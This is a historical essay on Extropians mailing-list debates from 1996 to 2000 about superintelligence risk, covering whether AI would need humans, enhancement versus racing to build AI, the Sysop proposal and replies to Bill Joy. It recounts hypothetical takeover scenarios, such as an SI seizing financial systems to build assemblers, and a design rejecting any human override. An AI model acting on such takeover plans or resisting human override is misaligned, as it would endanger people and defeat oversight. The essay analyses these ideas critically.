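The next day Clemmensen repeated that an SI would need people only until it had its own tools, and he described what he would do if he were part of the first SI. He would take control of the financial system, or at least of a large amount of money, order machine tools from manufacturers, and hire people to build the first assemblers, the molecular machines that could build others. Within weeks the SI would have more intelligence, senses and limbs than all of humanity. It would then lack only knowledge, and he still thought it could work out most of that for itself.

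The plan begins as Forste recommended, with money, orders and wages, but he and Clemmensen disagreed about how long that would last. Clemmensen's "weeks" were as implausible as before. His argument works nearly as well if the period is thirty years, though, while Forste's requires people to stay useful indefinitely.

Each of them was partly right about knowledge. An SI can't work out by pure thought which press sticks. It has to look or ask someone who has looked. But an SI with enough senses can look for itself. Hayek was writing about economies that exist to supply people with what they want, which depend heavily on what people know about their fields, machines and customers. An SI that wants a factory only for its metal doesn't need to know how the factory works. Hayek's argument might still apply to the SI's own empire, which could be too large for one mind to plan, but a market among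 machines wouldn't have to include any people.

Trade benefits both sides even when one of them is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But the weaker side may still not earn enough to live on. The United States had more than twenty million horses in the 1910s and about three million in 1960. Horses could still do some work, but little of it earned enough to cover their feed.

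### Would machines live somewhere else?

Sandberg had offered another reason for calm on 26 August 1996, when he proposed that such machines and people would occupy separate niches. He called the earth "the Sixth Circle of Hell" for a machine built for space, and thought such machines would want interesting biological experiences from people. He compared the separate niches to Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which minds of different power live in different zones of the galaxy.

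On 18 November Max M combined this with the idea of rivalry, in reply to Musick's warning that machines would find people wasteful. He thought robots in space would have far more solar energy available than the small amounts of fossil and nuclear energy that people use. He also thought robots that mined hydrogen from Jupiter would look nothing like robots that collected sunlight on the moon. Signals between them would take hours, and even a simple software error could cut off a colony. The machines would soon differ as much as their habitats, and their goals would differ too. Some might want to put out the sun while others still needed it. They would probably fight among themselves and might even stop worrying about people, as nations at war are too busy to kill off "inferior" forms of life.

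The point about the sun is a good one, and it reverses Clemmensen's argument, because people can survive as a side effect of what a machine does as well as die as one. A machine on the moon that runs on sunlight would resist anyone who tried to put out the sun, and so would save the people on earth without meaning to. But people could not count on this protection, because the same machine would have no objection to putting collectors between the earth and the sun, provided they didn't shade the moon. The comparison with war is less apt, because warring nations burn many forests even though they seldom set out to destroy wildlife.

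Spike Jones revived the niche argument on the list in January 2001, writing that silicon and carbon intelligence had "different diets and different habitats" and could therefore coexist. J. R. Molloy agreed and called the subject perennial. Eugene Leitl disagreed, writing on 6 January that the diet was the same because both needed energy and mostly the same atoms. He doubted that silicon could form the intricate stable structures that a mind would need, so he expected the machines to use carbon too. He said the habitat was also the same, "surface of the Earth, at least initially".

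The asteroids contain plenty of carbon, so a shared need for it needn't cause conflict for ever. But AIs would begin on earth, where people build them and where the power stations, factories and cables are. More had warned on the first day of a period in which people and machines would share the same space. A machine that could eventually do better in the asteroid belt would still have to get there, and it would naturally use the nearest resources first. Sandberg himself said the niches would "overlap". Species with overlapping niches often do end up in separate ones, but usually because one species has lost the part they shared.

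Jones's second reason for optimism was that advanced societies can afford to protect wildlife, and people would be the wildlife of an advanced machine civilisation, at least until they merged with it. Leitl answered that the wildlife was "dying just fine, despite the protection".

### Burkhead's corporations

On 17 November 1996, Burkhead wrote that the discussion had overlooked the powerful artificial beings that already existed. He proposed widening the idea of a machine to include governments and corporations, which people create but do not always control, and which make many things, including more intelligent machines. He thought life had become less of a struggle for most people as such machines improved. He considered a war with robots possible but unlikely. If one did come, self-improvement would not guarantee anyone's survival, and people would first need to understand that nobody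 survives alone. They would have to belong to an army, which he counted as another kind of robot.

On 22 November, five days after asking somebody to convince him that his fears were mistaken, Musick more or less convinced himself. He reasoned that power is the ability to achieve one's goals, and that a being achieves more when many others have an interest in helping it. The most powerful beings would therefore be those valuable to the most others. They would cooperate with as many people as possible and even want to make people more intelligent, since more intelligent people are more useful. He cited the bacteria in the human body as an example of a successful partnership.

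Forste reached the same conclusion by different reasoning, and Musick himself allowed for an exception when he wrote that powerful beings would hire people for a task "as long as there wasn't a more efficient device". The example of bacteria doesn't settle the question, because people look after the bacteria they need and scrub off the others. A few days earlier, Musick had used bacteria to illustrate how little the machines would care, since people kill millions of them whenever they brush their teeth.

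The next day, Burkhead (1996) copied part of Musick's post in *The Power of Symbiosis*, replacing "being" with "corporation", and the result read quite naturally. He concluded that an advanced being would amount to a corporation, or possibly an army, a state or a church. He called it an illusion to think there could be an advanced being "which does not incorporate humans within it".

That was true of every very powerful organisation in 1996, and it explains why Sun Microsystems was no threat to him. Its managers breathed the same air as he did, and it could not sell computers or write software without people. But people on the list were asking what would happen when a machine could do these things without them. Burkhead ruled this out by definition, without arguing for it. His other examples, states and armies, are not very reassuring, because they consist entirely of people and still killed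 tens of millions of people in the twentieth century.

Burkhead did offer an argument later, in April 1999, while defending a website called Geniebusters. By "Genie" he meant an entity with at least human intelligence that worked for free. He asked members to imagine that he summoned the head of Exxon, told him to lay a pipeline from Burkhead's back yard to the Saudi oil fields within five years, and watched the whole company drop everything else to do it. Nobody would believe this. He then asked them to imagine the same company with employees the size of mites, and saw no reason why it would take his orders when the real Exxon wouldn't. He argued that robots are either automatons, which somebody has to do the work of programming, or agents, and then "you have to pay them". He said this was a point of logic and had nothing to do with what engineers could build.

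Yudkowsky had complained the day before that Burkhead was attacking a straw man, a popular simplification in *Engines of Creation* that later work had far surpassed. That was a fair criticism of the website, but it didn't address the question about pay.

The mite-sized employees would refuse because Burkhead had made them exact copies of Exxon's people, with mortgages and weekend plans. A machine needn't have such concerns. The superintelligence Bostrom described in 1997 would work on a physics problem without pay because solving it was its ultimate goal. A machine that wants to build pipelines is logically possible, though getting it to want the right pipeline may be very hard.

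If Burkhead was right, however, his conclusion is less comforting than he seems to have thought. He pictured people dealing with a group of robots as they would with any other contractor, which is close to Hanson's picture of free AIs that own property. A contractor works for money because he can't easily get what he wants without it, and because the law stops him from taking it. An AI that could make whatever it wanted, and had no police to fear, would have no reason to work for money.

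## Should people enhance themselves first, or build AI quickly and take the risk?

Members who doubted that police, markets or rival machines would restrain a superintelligence proposed that people become superintelligent themselves. This remedy suited the movement much better, because Extropians already believed in unlimited self-improvement. The danger mostly gave them a deadline for it. They disagreed about whether people could enhance themselves in time, and Yudkowsky came to think that the deadline was a reason to build AI as fast as possible.

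### Joining the machines or keeping up with them

In August 1996, Voss suggested that people should first develop AI as an extension of their own minds. Sandberg called this ideal. He expected people and machines that had started as one system to keep needing each other. People would "hitch a ride into a posthuman world" as an old but important part of something larger, like the brainstem, which nobody can survive without.

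The brain depends on its brainstem because evolution could not start again with a better design. A superintelligence could, so Clemmensen's point about hired people applies to the human part too. A brainstem also has very little influence on what the rest of the brain decides. The plan makes more sense for the early stages, when people inside the system could see what it was doing and influence what it became.

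Musick wanted people to keep up with the machines. In the November post where he compared people to soil bacteria, he wrote that the only realistic way to deal with the problem was for people to turn themselves into "incredibly powerful and intelligent beings". He was optimistic that they could do it if they advanced quickly enough, and he recommended starting at once with mental discipline. He told Burkhead that he had started training his mind to enjoy his life more, and would have done it even if his survival didn't depend on it.

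Mental discipline could not let people keep up with machines that can redesign themselves, because training does not change the brain's basic design. Keeping up would take technology that changed people as quickly as engineers could change machines, and nobody knew whether that was possible. Musick's plan also helped only those who followed it, and anyone who succeeded would become one of the powerful beings that ordinary people had to fear.

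### The dash for superintelligence

The longest argument about enhancement began on 7 September 1998 and continued on and off until March 2000. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, told the list that he no longer assumed he would survive the Singularity. He still expected the Powers to be ethical, but he now thought that efficiency might require them to take people apart for their atoms. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity was about the same whether he put the probabilities at 0 or at 90 per cent, because some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, and he asked why anyone should put it off.

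Den Otter answered six hours later that people could do more than hope. He thought hardly anybody outside the transhumanist movement understood what was coming, which gave its members a huge advantage. He said they should follow the relevant technologies closely, get rich by any effective means, set up a research facility and win the race to superintelligence by gradually uploading and augmenting human beings instead of building AIs.

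The next day Yudkowsky replied that the Extropians had no money and no power. He also thought enhancement was "too damn slow", since each improvement to the human brain would probably take at least a decade and would have to start in infancy to have a real effect. In another post that month, he described enhancement as a cycle with two stages, in which technology makes people cleverer and those people then have to invent better technology. An AI that improved itself would need only one stage.

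Yudkowsky trusted humans even less than AIs, and he thought the first enhanced people would simply build an AI anyway, since it is easier to design a new mind than to untangle an evolved one. When Joe Jenkins asked what he meant, he said that somebody would have to think until he understood what the brain does and how, and then program that into a computer. This makes AI look harder than he had suggested, because the designer has to do much of the untangling first. He may still have been right, since an engineer who understands how birds fly will find it easier to build an aeroplane than to improve a bird.

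On 9 September den Otter argued that if making a superintelligence out of people took a few years longer than making one out of machines, members should weigh the risk of a worldwide disaster in those extra years against the risk that an AI would kill everyone. He thought waiting was better, because within a decade or two people could move into space and be safe from wars on earth. He told Yudkowsky to ask what was safer, not what was easier. He was right to compare these risks, but far too hopeful about space. Nobody has yet built a settlement beyond earth that could last without supplies from it.

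### A race with one winner

By March 1999 Yudkowsky had given dates for the events he feared, and den Otter quoted those dates on 25 March. A "seed AI" was an AI that would improve itself until it became a Power.

| Event | Earliest | Most realistic |
|---|---|---|
| War with nanotechnology | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| A seed AI becomes a Power | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human becomes a Power | 2025 | 2040 |

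Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology because he expected that one person in a laboratory could use it to build an arsenal within hours. Nobody could then safely wait to see what a rival was doing, and there would be too many rivals for a balance of power.

Den Otter thought Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong danger. He considered nanotechnology fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people. But he thought any Power "which isn't you", whether human or AI, was completely unpredictable, and that you would be at its mercy, as you would be at God's if he existed. He concluded that a rational person would delay the Singularity, at almost any cost, until he could become a Power himself, and he proposed waiting on Mars.

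Yudkowsky asked why anybody else should help den Otter build a Mars colony on those terms. If every other Power is a deadly threat, everyone has the same reason to sabotage everyone else's attempts, and only one of six billion people can win. He thought den Otter had at most a one in a hundred chance of being that person. The objection is strong because den Otter's rule works only for someone whose rivals don't follow it.

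The same day, den Otter told another member, Michael Lorrey, that a small "Singularity group" could pool its money and brains and have all its members transcend, or become Powers, at the same moment. Lorrey had suggested using lie detectors to keep out untrustworthy people, and something like an oath of office for the rest. Den Otter replied that the really dangerous people would get through, and that even the most benevolent person could turn into a genocidal Power. By that reasoning, the other members of his group were as great a threat to him as any AI, and his own values might also change when he transcended.

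In April, Burkhead said he would rather improve his own mind than build an AI, and he thought the improvement could happen gradually without getting out of control. That might well have been safer for him, but it would not have stopped anyone else from building a dangerous machine.

### What the coin flip had to beat

Later on 25 March, Yudkowsky wrote that predicting how the Powers would treat people was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He simply didn't know. But he also wrote that, once he had allowed for everything that had to happen first, this chance was larger "by an order of magnitude" than all the other happy outcomes put together. His argument for speed runs roughly as follows:

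1. War with nanotechnology will probably destroy humanity unless a superintelligence arrives first.
2. People can build an AI sooner than they can turn a person into a Power.
3. A Power that used to be human is no more likely to be kind than an AI.
4. So the best available chance is to build an AI as fast as possible, even if the AI is as likely to be hostile as kind.

Yudkowsky's figures fit this fairly well. He gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of making it, and his writing from August suggests he meant the chance of getting AI before the war. If the AI then had an even chance of being kind, people would have about a 15 per cent chance of a good outcome through AI, and at most about 1.5 per cent through everything else. In August he gave den Otter's uploading plan a 1 per cent chance.

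Under either plan, people have to survive the years before anyone can build an AI, so the danger in those years is no reason to prefer one plan, except that hurrying might shorten them. After that, hurrying is better if the chance of a kind AI is greater than the chance of surviving the extra years multiplied by the chance that enhanced people treat everyone else well. Of the inputs below, only the 50 per cent and 10 per cent chances of a kind AI come from Yudkowsky, and the rest are illustrative.

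| Case | AI is kind | Humanity survives the extra years | Enhanced people are kind | Good outcome if people hurry | Good outcome if they wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting very dangerous, AI an even chance | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Waiting very dangerous, AI probably hostile | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Waiting fairly safe, AI an even chance | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Waiting fairly safe, AI probably hostile | 10% | 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% |

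Whether to hurry depends on how dangerous it is to wait. If war in the extra years is nearly certain, hurrying is the better choice even when the AI will probably be hostile. This is how Yudkowsky could write in August that on some days he put the chance of benevolence at 10 per cent and that AI was still humanity's best chance. If the extra years are fairly safe, hurrying with a 10 per cent chance of benevolence is a terrible choice.

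A 10 per cent chance of surviving from 2020 to 2040 means an extinction risk of about 11 per cent a year, and an 80 per cent chance means about 1 per cent a year. Yudkowsky had reasons to think nanotechnology would be dangerous, but they didn't show that the yearly risk was closer to 11 per cent than to 1.

Den Otter also doubted that a war would kill everyone. He thought people in a simple bunker somewhere remote, such as the middle of Australia, might hold out until they had built a spaceship, whereas a hostile AI would leave no survivors. Yudkowsky answered that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons and that only an AI could have a conscience. This doesn't address den Otter's point, because if some people survived a war, however horrible, humanity would still have got through the wait.

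Given his views in 1998, Yudkowsky had little reason to fear that somebody else would build an AI while the enhancers waited. He had told den Otter that what happens in a Singularity depends far more on external factors than on initial conditions. If so, a stranger's AI would be as likely to turn out well as his own, and his only remaining reasons for haste would be war and other disasters.

### How long was the wait?

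Den Otter's best argument was that Yudkowsky's date for uploading was too late. Yudkowsky had based his estimate of 2040 on a paper about mapping the brain by Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher. On 5 August 1999 den Otter pointed out that Merkle had extrapolated from conventional technology and left nanotechnology out. Yet Yudkowsky expected engineers to develop almost everything Drexler had described within a year of building the first assembler. If assemblers arrived around 2015, it made little sense to expect uploading to take another 25 years. Den Otter bet on 2020, the year Yudkowsky had given for AI. If den Otter was right, uploading would arrive as soon as AI, and Yudkowsky would lose his main reason for preferring AI.

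Yudkowsky had argued that a faithful upload would need help from a superhuman intelligence, and that anyone who went first without it was a suicide volunteer. He had a point, because someone could own a machine that scans brains without knowing how to improve a brain safely. Den Otter proposed to learn by experimenting on animals and then on people who didn't grasp what uploading could make them. He imagined keen computer gamers lining up for it. The plan was shocking, and it wouldn't have worked for long once the gamers found out. Still, Yudkowsky's two forecasts were hard to reconcile. He expected nanotechnology to advance fast enough to destroy the world by 2015 but to be of little help with uploading for decades afterwards.

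Comparing the chances of survival also leaves out the years that people live before a disaster. Den Otter thought an extra decade was worth having even if death was the most likely ending. Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had lived about five trillion person-years, so another decade for six billion people would add only about 1 per cent. Den Otter answered that earlier generations were irrelevant, and that the decade mattered to each person who got it. He was right, because sixty billion person-years are not worth less when many other people have already lived and died.

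Yudkowsky was "real big on" amplifying human intelligence by means other than uploading, and he told den Otter to go ahead with uploading too. He objected only to holding AI back so that uploading could come first. He expected a nanotechnology war to blow up the world but said he would do nothing to prevent it, even though any success in preventing it would have made it safer to wait.

The forecast war didn't come by 2015, and nobody has built the assemblers it required. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a polemic against Yudkowsky, lists a similar prediction for 2010 among his failures. The missing technology shows that this danger was much further away than he thought. Survival alone wouldn't show that, since people can survive a dangerous period by luck.

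### Thirty per cent against a tenth of one per cent

In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the argument on 12 March 2000 with a new proposal. If advanced minds don't all converge on one ultimate goal, he reasoned, people could build an AI that followed its original instructions for lack of anything better to do. He called it the Sysop Mind, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. It would let everyone upload and upgrade, and stop them from harming one another. Yudkowsky thought that before 2015 people could realistically create a seed AI with these instructions, but not upload a thousand people simultaneously.

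Den Otter compared superhuman AI to Russian roulette and asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He argued that even a simple glitch might change its goals, and that nobody living under it would then be strong enough to stop it. He would accept such an AI only as a last resort, for example if "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying nanomachines, was already eating the planet.

On 14 March Yudkowsky asked all the major Extropians and their organisations to agree on an answer. He gave the Sysop at least a 30 per cent chance of working. Without a Sysop, he gave any particular person at most a 0.1 per cent chance of uploading successfully, even with the technology. He said that only which chance was higher mattered. A member called sayke replied that he wasn't trying to get a consensus, only to persuade people or have them persuade him.

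Den Otter asked how Yudkowsky had got the figures. Yudkowsky had called them "the facts" a day earlier, but he answered that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air". The 0.1 per cent came from assuming that only one member of a group of a thousand uploaders could benefit.

On 18 March Yudkowsky defended a probability of 10 to 70 per cent for the Sysop. He argued that anyone who put it below 10 per cent would have to be very sure that hostile goals were inevitable or that designers couldn't make goals stable, and that nobody knew enough to be that sure. But the same argument would give uploading at least 10 per cent, since nobody knew whether a group of uploads could keep the peace either. Uncertainty can also justify a probability below 10 per cent. If a plan has five steps and each has an even chance, it works about 3 per cent of the time.

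The figure for uploading holds only if the uploads must fight until one is left. Den Otter expected them to deter one another, as nuclear powers do. If, for illustration, deterrence had a 5 per cent chance of working and everyone in the group surviving, each member's chance of survival would be just over 5 per cent, about fifty times Yudkowsky's maximum. On 26 March Yudkowsky accepted that such a standoff might be stable, putting the chance at 20 to 40 per cent if a group of Powers ever reached it. But he denied that they could reach it, because the first upload to get ahead while upgrading would become the only Power. That is a good reason to doubt the plan, but it depends on the very fast self-improvement that Bostrom and Hanson had disagreed about in 1996.

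Den Otter also argued that 0.1 per cent control over the situation was better than none. Yudkowsky had already answered this sensibly in a reply to sayke, writing that maintaining control consists of using the tool most likely to work. A passenger who can't fly is safer with a pilot than flying the plane himself. But control also lets people correct mistakes, and Yudkowsky had considered and rejected giving programmers a way to override the Sysop. He thought the social anxiety caused by planning an override would do more harm than not having one. People would "just have to get it right the first time", though he added that this meant tolerating flaws rather than avoiding them all.

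Den Otter eventually made a large concession, which Yudkowsky quoted on 26 March. He wrote that if nanotechnology was fairly easy and soon became uncontrollable, and AI was much easier than upgrading people, then Yudkowsky's approach made sense "as a last desperate effort of a dying race". He also found the range of 10 to 70 per cent "reasonable enough", if somewhat optimistic. Yudkowsky replied that this was the situation they were in. Den Otter still preferred to remain himself and stay in control, but much of their disagreement was now about technology.

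### Waiting to build a better AI

Both men treated waiting as a way to get uploading first. They gave little thought to waiting so that people could build a safer AI, although the Sysop proposal made this an obvious possibility. If the AI's instructions mattered, more time might produce better ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that a hurried AI has a 30 per cent chance of turning out well and that ten more years of work would raise this to 50 per cent. Waiting is then worthwhile if humanity has more than a 60 per cent chance of surviving those ten years, which means a yearly risk below about 5 per cent. A careful group would also need to keep a hasty one from finishing first.

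Den Otter had a plan for slowing AI researchers down, though he wanted the time for uploading. Fabulich asked him on the list what he meant by having AI research "curbed". Den Otter said he didn't mean by the state, because outlawing things never stopped anything. He suggested that concerned people contact the scientists most likely to succeed, and their funders, and explain that the work might wipe out humanity. He thought most of them were naive rather than evil and would listen to rational arguments. If they didn't, he would resort to more "coercive" means, which he left to the reader's imagination. Persuasion was worth trying and required no new technology, but the threat would have undermined it, because scientists who expect their critics to use force have a good reason to work in secret.

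Yudkowsky worked to bring about the Singularity quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and actions he thought people needed to reach it, and proposed an institution to carry out the plan. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, and by 2004 Yudkowsky was writing that he had been wrong about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences).

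## Were the people who gave warnings accused of pessimism?

Outsiders often saw the Extropians as strong enthusiasts for technology. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, introduced them to British newspaper readers as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult", and Goertzel wrote that they wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible. These descriptions could give the impression that members accused anyone who warned about AI of pessimism.

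Accusations of pessimism are rare in the surviving posts about AI, and no member seems to have cited dynamic optimism in a post to argue against an AI warning. Such a post could still exist in the large archive or among the lost posts from before 1996, and members may have complained in private. But in the 2004 post where Yudkowsky admitted his mistake about benevolent superintelligences, he recalled that people on the Extropians list had "bugged" him about it because they thought he was too hopeful.

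### The doomsayer and the ostrich

The best evidence that a member feared being called a pessimist is Musick's remark in November 1996, "I hate to be a doomsayer, and generally I am not". He had just predicted that machines would take people apart for their matter, and he added that he was optimistic about people's chances of keeping up. He probably expected disapproval, though people apologise for bad news in most company. The members who answered him disputed his reasoning and did not comment on his mood.

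At least one optimist was just as uneasy about his hopes. In September, Forste had wondered whether he was "being an ostrich" about superintelligence. More, who wrote the principle, almost certainly did not think it ruled out warnings about AI, because he gave one himself a month after posting it.

Brodsky came closest to a theory of why some people are gloomy, in the November 1996 discussion of dynamic optimism. He thought that much scepticism, at least about personal relationships, came from mentally replaying bad experiences, and that most people miss opportunities because they are too sceptical. Somebody could have used this against Musick, but it would have explained his fears poorly, since nobody had any experience of superintelligence.

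### Why More changed the name

Members criticised the phrase "dynamic optimism". On 4 September 1998, in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked for comments on a new draft of the creed, which had seven principles instead of five and a slightly more sober style. Fabulich replied the same day that he preferred "Critical Optimism", because he constantly had to explain "dynamic optimism".

More at first kept the word "Dynamic". He wrote on 10 September that it contrasted with "passive", and that he wanted to exclude the kind of optimism in which people sit back and wait. Fabulich answered that anyone who announced "I'm dynamically optimistic!" would sound like the Pollyannas rejected in the Principles. Broderick, who said he wasn't an Extropian, thought the word belonged in advertisements for washing powder, acne cures and Charles Atlas's "Dynamic Tension" muscle-building courses. He also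 had doubts about "Critical", because many people hear it as whiny and pessimistic.

On 12 September More proposed "Practical Optimism", which he thought suggested both action and critical thought, without any New Age associations. Broderick found it a little musty, like the title of a Victorian magazine for self-taught mechanics. Damien Sullivan had once tried to explain the movement to someone by reciting the Principles, and thought he had sounded like a cult member. He rather liked "Critical Optimism", because it seemed like a contradiction and might make people stop and ask about it.

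The members who discussed the name were worried about sounding silly, and nobody who objected to it gave AI as a reason. The timing might suggest that AI had something to do with the change. On 7 September Yudkowsky had told the list that he no longer assumed he would survive the Singularity, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea of the Singularity there from 6 to 19 September. Fabulich did mention a neural net in his first post, but only as an imaginary system that might replace the market and make ownership obsolete. In reply, More joked that his principle of self-direction might become obsolete if a "virulent borg" absorbed everyone.

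The final text, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), changed the name but little else, and kept the 1996 wording on faith, pessimism and problems almost unchanged. It included Fabulich's word after all, in the sentence "Practical optimism means critical optimism." It lists AI under another principle, Intelligent Technology, among many technologies that would speed up a transformation of people's lives for the better.

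That other principle contains the words a member could most easily have used against a warning. More wrote that profound innovation "excites rather than frightens us" and that Extropians regard timidity as unworthy of them. Taken literally, this implies that a good Extropian would not be frightened. But the same passage keeps More's line in favour of cautious development, so a member who gave a warning could have quoted that line in reply.

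### A playground or a minefield

Four months later Yudkowsky, the more worried party, attacked the principle over danger. On 18 January 1999 he wrote, "Screw dynamic optimism." He called the future a minefield and saw no reason for "raving optimism", because new technologies always find military uses and each advance makes it cheaper to wipe out humanity. More (1999) asked him to make sure he knew what the principle meant, saying that it was now called Practical Optimism and didn't imply a future without dangers.

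Half an hour later Yudkowsky quoted the principle's sentence about not letting problems dominate and said he disagreed with it. He thought negative states of mind probably call up a higher order of intelligence than positive ones, given how minds evolved. He also thought problems *should* dominate people's thinking, beginning with survival and the Singularity. He wanted people to worry about creating "the Culture", the rich and peaceful civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, only after that. "Someone has to keep track of the threats," he wrote.

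Curt Adams (1999) replied that the principle dismissed only defeatism, and that fear, concern and worry had their place. He thought possible solutions and opportunities should dominate people's thinking, and said he was far more productive when he was enthusiastic. He also confirmed that the name had changed because he and several others thought the old one suggested the "brain-dead optimism" of sales seminars, though none of them believed the Extropy Institute meant it that way.

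Neither man had much evidence about the effects of moods. Fear may well help people notice a threat, but it's less clear that it helps them solve a design problem that takes ten years. Adams's enthusiasm helped him get more done, but that doesn't mean it helped him see what could go wrong.

On the second point, Adams and Yudkowsky disagreed less than they seemed to, because nobody can look for a solution without thinking about the problem. They still disagreed about how to divide attention between dangers and opportunities. Adams wanted people to think about both, while Yudkowsky put survival first. If extinction is a serious possibility, Yudkowsky's priority is better, since people can take up most opportunities later if they survive.

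More's reply showed that the principle acknowledges dangers, but it didn't address Yudkowsky's objection, which was to how much attention the principle gave them. The change of name hadn't affected the amount of attention.

Neither More nor Adams called Yudkowsky a pessimist. His complaint was about military technology and deliberate misuse, not AI, which he wanted people to build quickly. In September 1999 he told a newcomer, Stan Kretler, "Yep, you're a naive technophile, all right." Kretler had written that he saw few naive technophiles on the list, and that taking "controlled sips from a tidal wave" of technology seemed easy enough. Yudkowsky replied that one person can take controlled sips, but a thousand people can't, and neither can two competitors.

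### Bill Joy and the Luddites

Members were much ruder about an outsider, Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". He dated his unease to autumn 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a conference. He proposed "relinquishment", a worldwide agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies and to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

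The issue with Joy's essay reached list members in mid-March 2000. Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it a little sad to see that attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) He also reported that Joy had expressed sympathy for the ideas, though not the methods, of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people. Lorrey added one line about Joy: "He must be taking on his dotage."

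"Luddite" is a fair name for part of Joy's proposal, since he wanted to stop some technologies. But unlike the Luddites, who feared for their wages, he feared extinction, and the label doesn't address that fear. It was also awkward for Clark to dismiss it, because he had argued in 1998 that nobody can outsmart a vastly more intelligent mind.

Others made better arguments. Finney called Joy's essay a one-sided polemic in a calm style. He complained that Joy wrote at length about the dangers but said nothing about the risks of the worldwide monitoring that relinquishment would need, or about the poor people who would die if it held back economic growth. He also objected that Joy offered only a quotation from Moravec on robots, and ignored the economic argument that people can trade with machines that outdo them at everything.

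Finney also argued that the odds matter, not just the stakes. People had feared that computers around the world would fail in the year 2000, and one writer used to sign his posts with a line saying that the stakes mattered and not the odds. Finney admitted that he had been fooled. After the New Year passed quietly, he thought the odds of catastrophe had been close to zero all along.

The lesson about odds is right, but the example is complicated. Companies had spent years repairing their programs, and a prevented disaster looks afterwards like one that was never coming. But countries that had made far fewer repairs also came through well. Neither fact is much evidence about superhuman AI, and Finney offered no odds for that.

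Hanson thought Joy had written a sermon. He picked out Joy's claim that people who moved into machines would probably lose their humanity, and compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who sees that the young are different and concludes that the world is going to hell. This is a good reply when descendants change "incrementally and voluntarily", the case Hanson described, but it doesn't address people whom machines displace against their will. Hanson was fairer than Clark about the Unabomber, and asked why a person who does evil things must be wrong about everything.

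An earlier post went further. It was probably also by Finney, though the archive's copy is missing the sender's name. The writer observed that most people wouldn't fight their own children to avoid being succeeded, yet would fight intelligent machines. This sounded to him like "mindless genetic programming talking". He may have been right about where the feeling comes from, but an inherited fear can still be a response to a real danger, as the fear of heights is.

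Some members at least partly agreed with Joy. Zero Powers was glad to see the essay and shared Joy's concern. As he understood it, Kurzweil gave humanity a 50 per cent chance of avoiding extinction, and Powers wanted more convincing before he voted to take that chance. Ken Clements found the essay very well written and expected it to be a turning point, mainly because the public would learn from it that the technology was real. But he thought Joy had overlooked that, in the long run, species come and go.

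The plainest use of the word "pessimist" in this thread was about Kurzweil. In his answer to Powers, Robert Bradbury wrote that Kurzweil was "a pessimist", whatever Kurzweil thought of himself, and disputed his estimate of humanity's chances of survival, which Bradbury put at more like 80 to 90 per cent. That still left a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, and Bradbury said he worried most about "self-evolving AI's with no moral code".

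Bradbury also argued that slowing down would lead to more deaths, because hunger alone killed about as many people as a full 747 crashing every hour. At 400 passengers a flight, that is about 3.5 million deaths a year. Even if the new technologies would have ended hunger at once, a ten-year delay would lead to 35 million deaths, or about 0.6 per cent of the six billion people then alive. By his own figures, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

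### More's reply to Joy

More was courteous at first. On 14 March he told the list that he hadn't yet read Joy's essay but was on a private mailing list with him, and he offered to pass on members' questions. More's answer, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), appeared on the Extropy Institute's website on 7 May. More (2000) announced it to the press eleven days later in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*.

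More praised Joy's courage in setting out his fears, and accused him of "unbalanced fear-mongering". His case against relinquishment had two parts:

1. It can't work. Six billion people will not agree to give up technologies that offer them wealth, health and weapons, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only the responsible developers hold back, the others get ahead. Open societies should therefore develop the technologies faster, together with defences against them.
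2. It is wrong. Billions of people suffer from diseases that the technologies could cure. More called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", which happens to people one at a time and so attracts no protests.

He agreed that AI was dangerous. He considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and he wanted people to put more thought into limiting "runaway independent superintelligent AI". He wrote that Extropians had already addressed "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI", and he agreed that they must continue to do so. He suggested absorbing the machines into human bodies and organisations, so that "They become part of us."

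The first part is a strong argument against a worldwide ban but a much weaker one for speed in AI. Being ahead helps with a new germ, because a country that understands the germ can make a vaccine against it. With AI, the danger may come from the machine that the careful country builds, so being first doesn't help if the work on the machine's values isn't finished. More himself had warned in 1996 that researchers must attend to the values they built in.

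The second part improves on Bradbury's argument because it counts ageing. About 150,000 people were dying every day, from all causes. If the technologies could have saved every one of them, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 550 million people, or 9 per cent of everyone alive. Counting only people already living, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 9 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. That is a serious objection to waiting, though it assumes that the cures were about to arrive and that the delay would hold up all of them. A delay that covered only superhuman AI would not hold up most medical research.

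More went further, quoting Nietzsche and writing that he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's odds. This is surprising, because he had told de Vries that he had no interest in self-sacrifice. People may risk their own lives for knowledge if they wish, but Joy was worried about a risk that a few laboratories would take on behalf of everyone.

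### An outsider and the members

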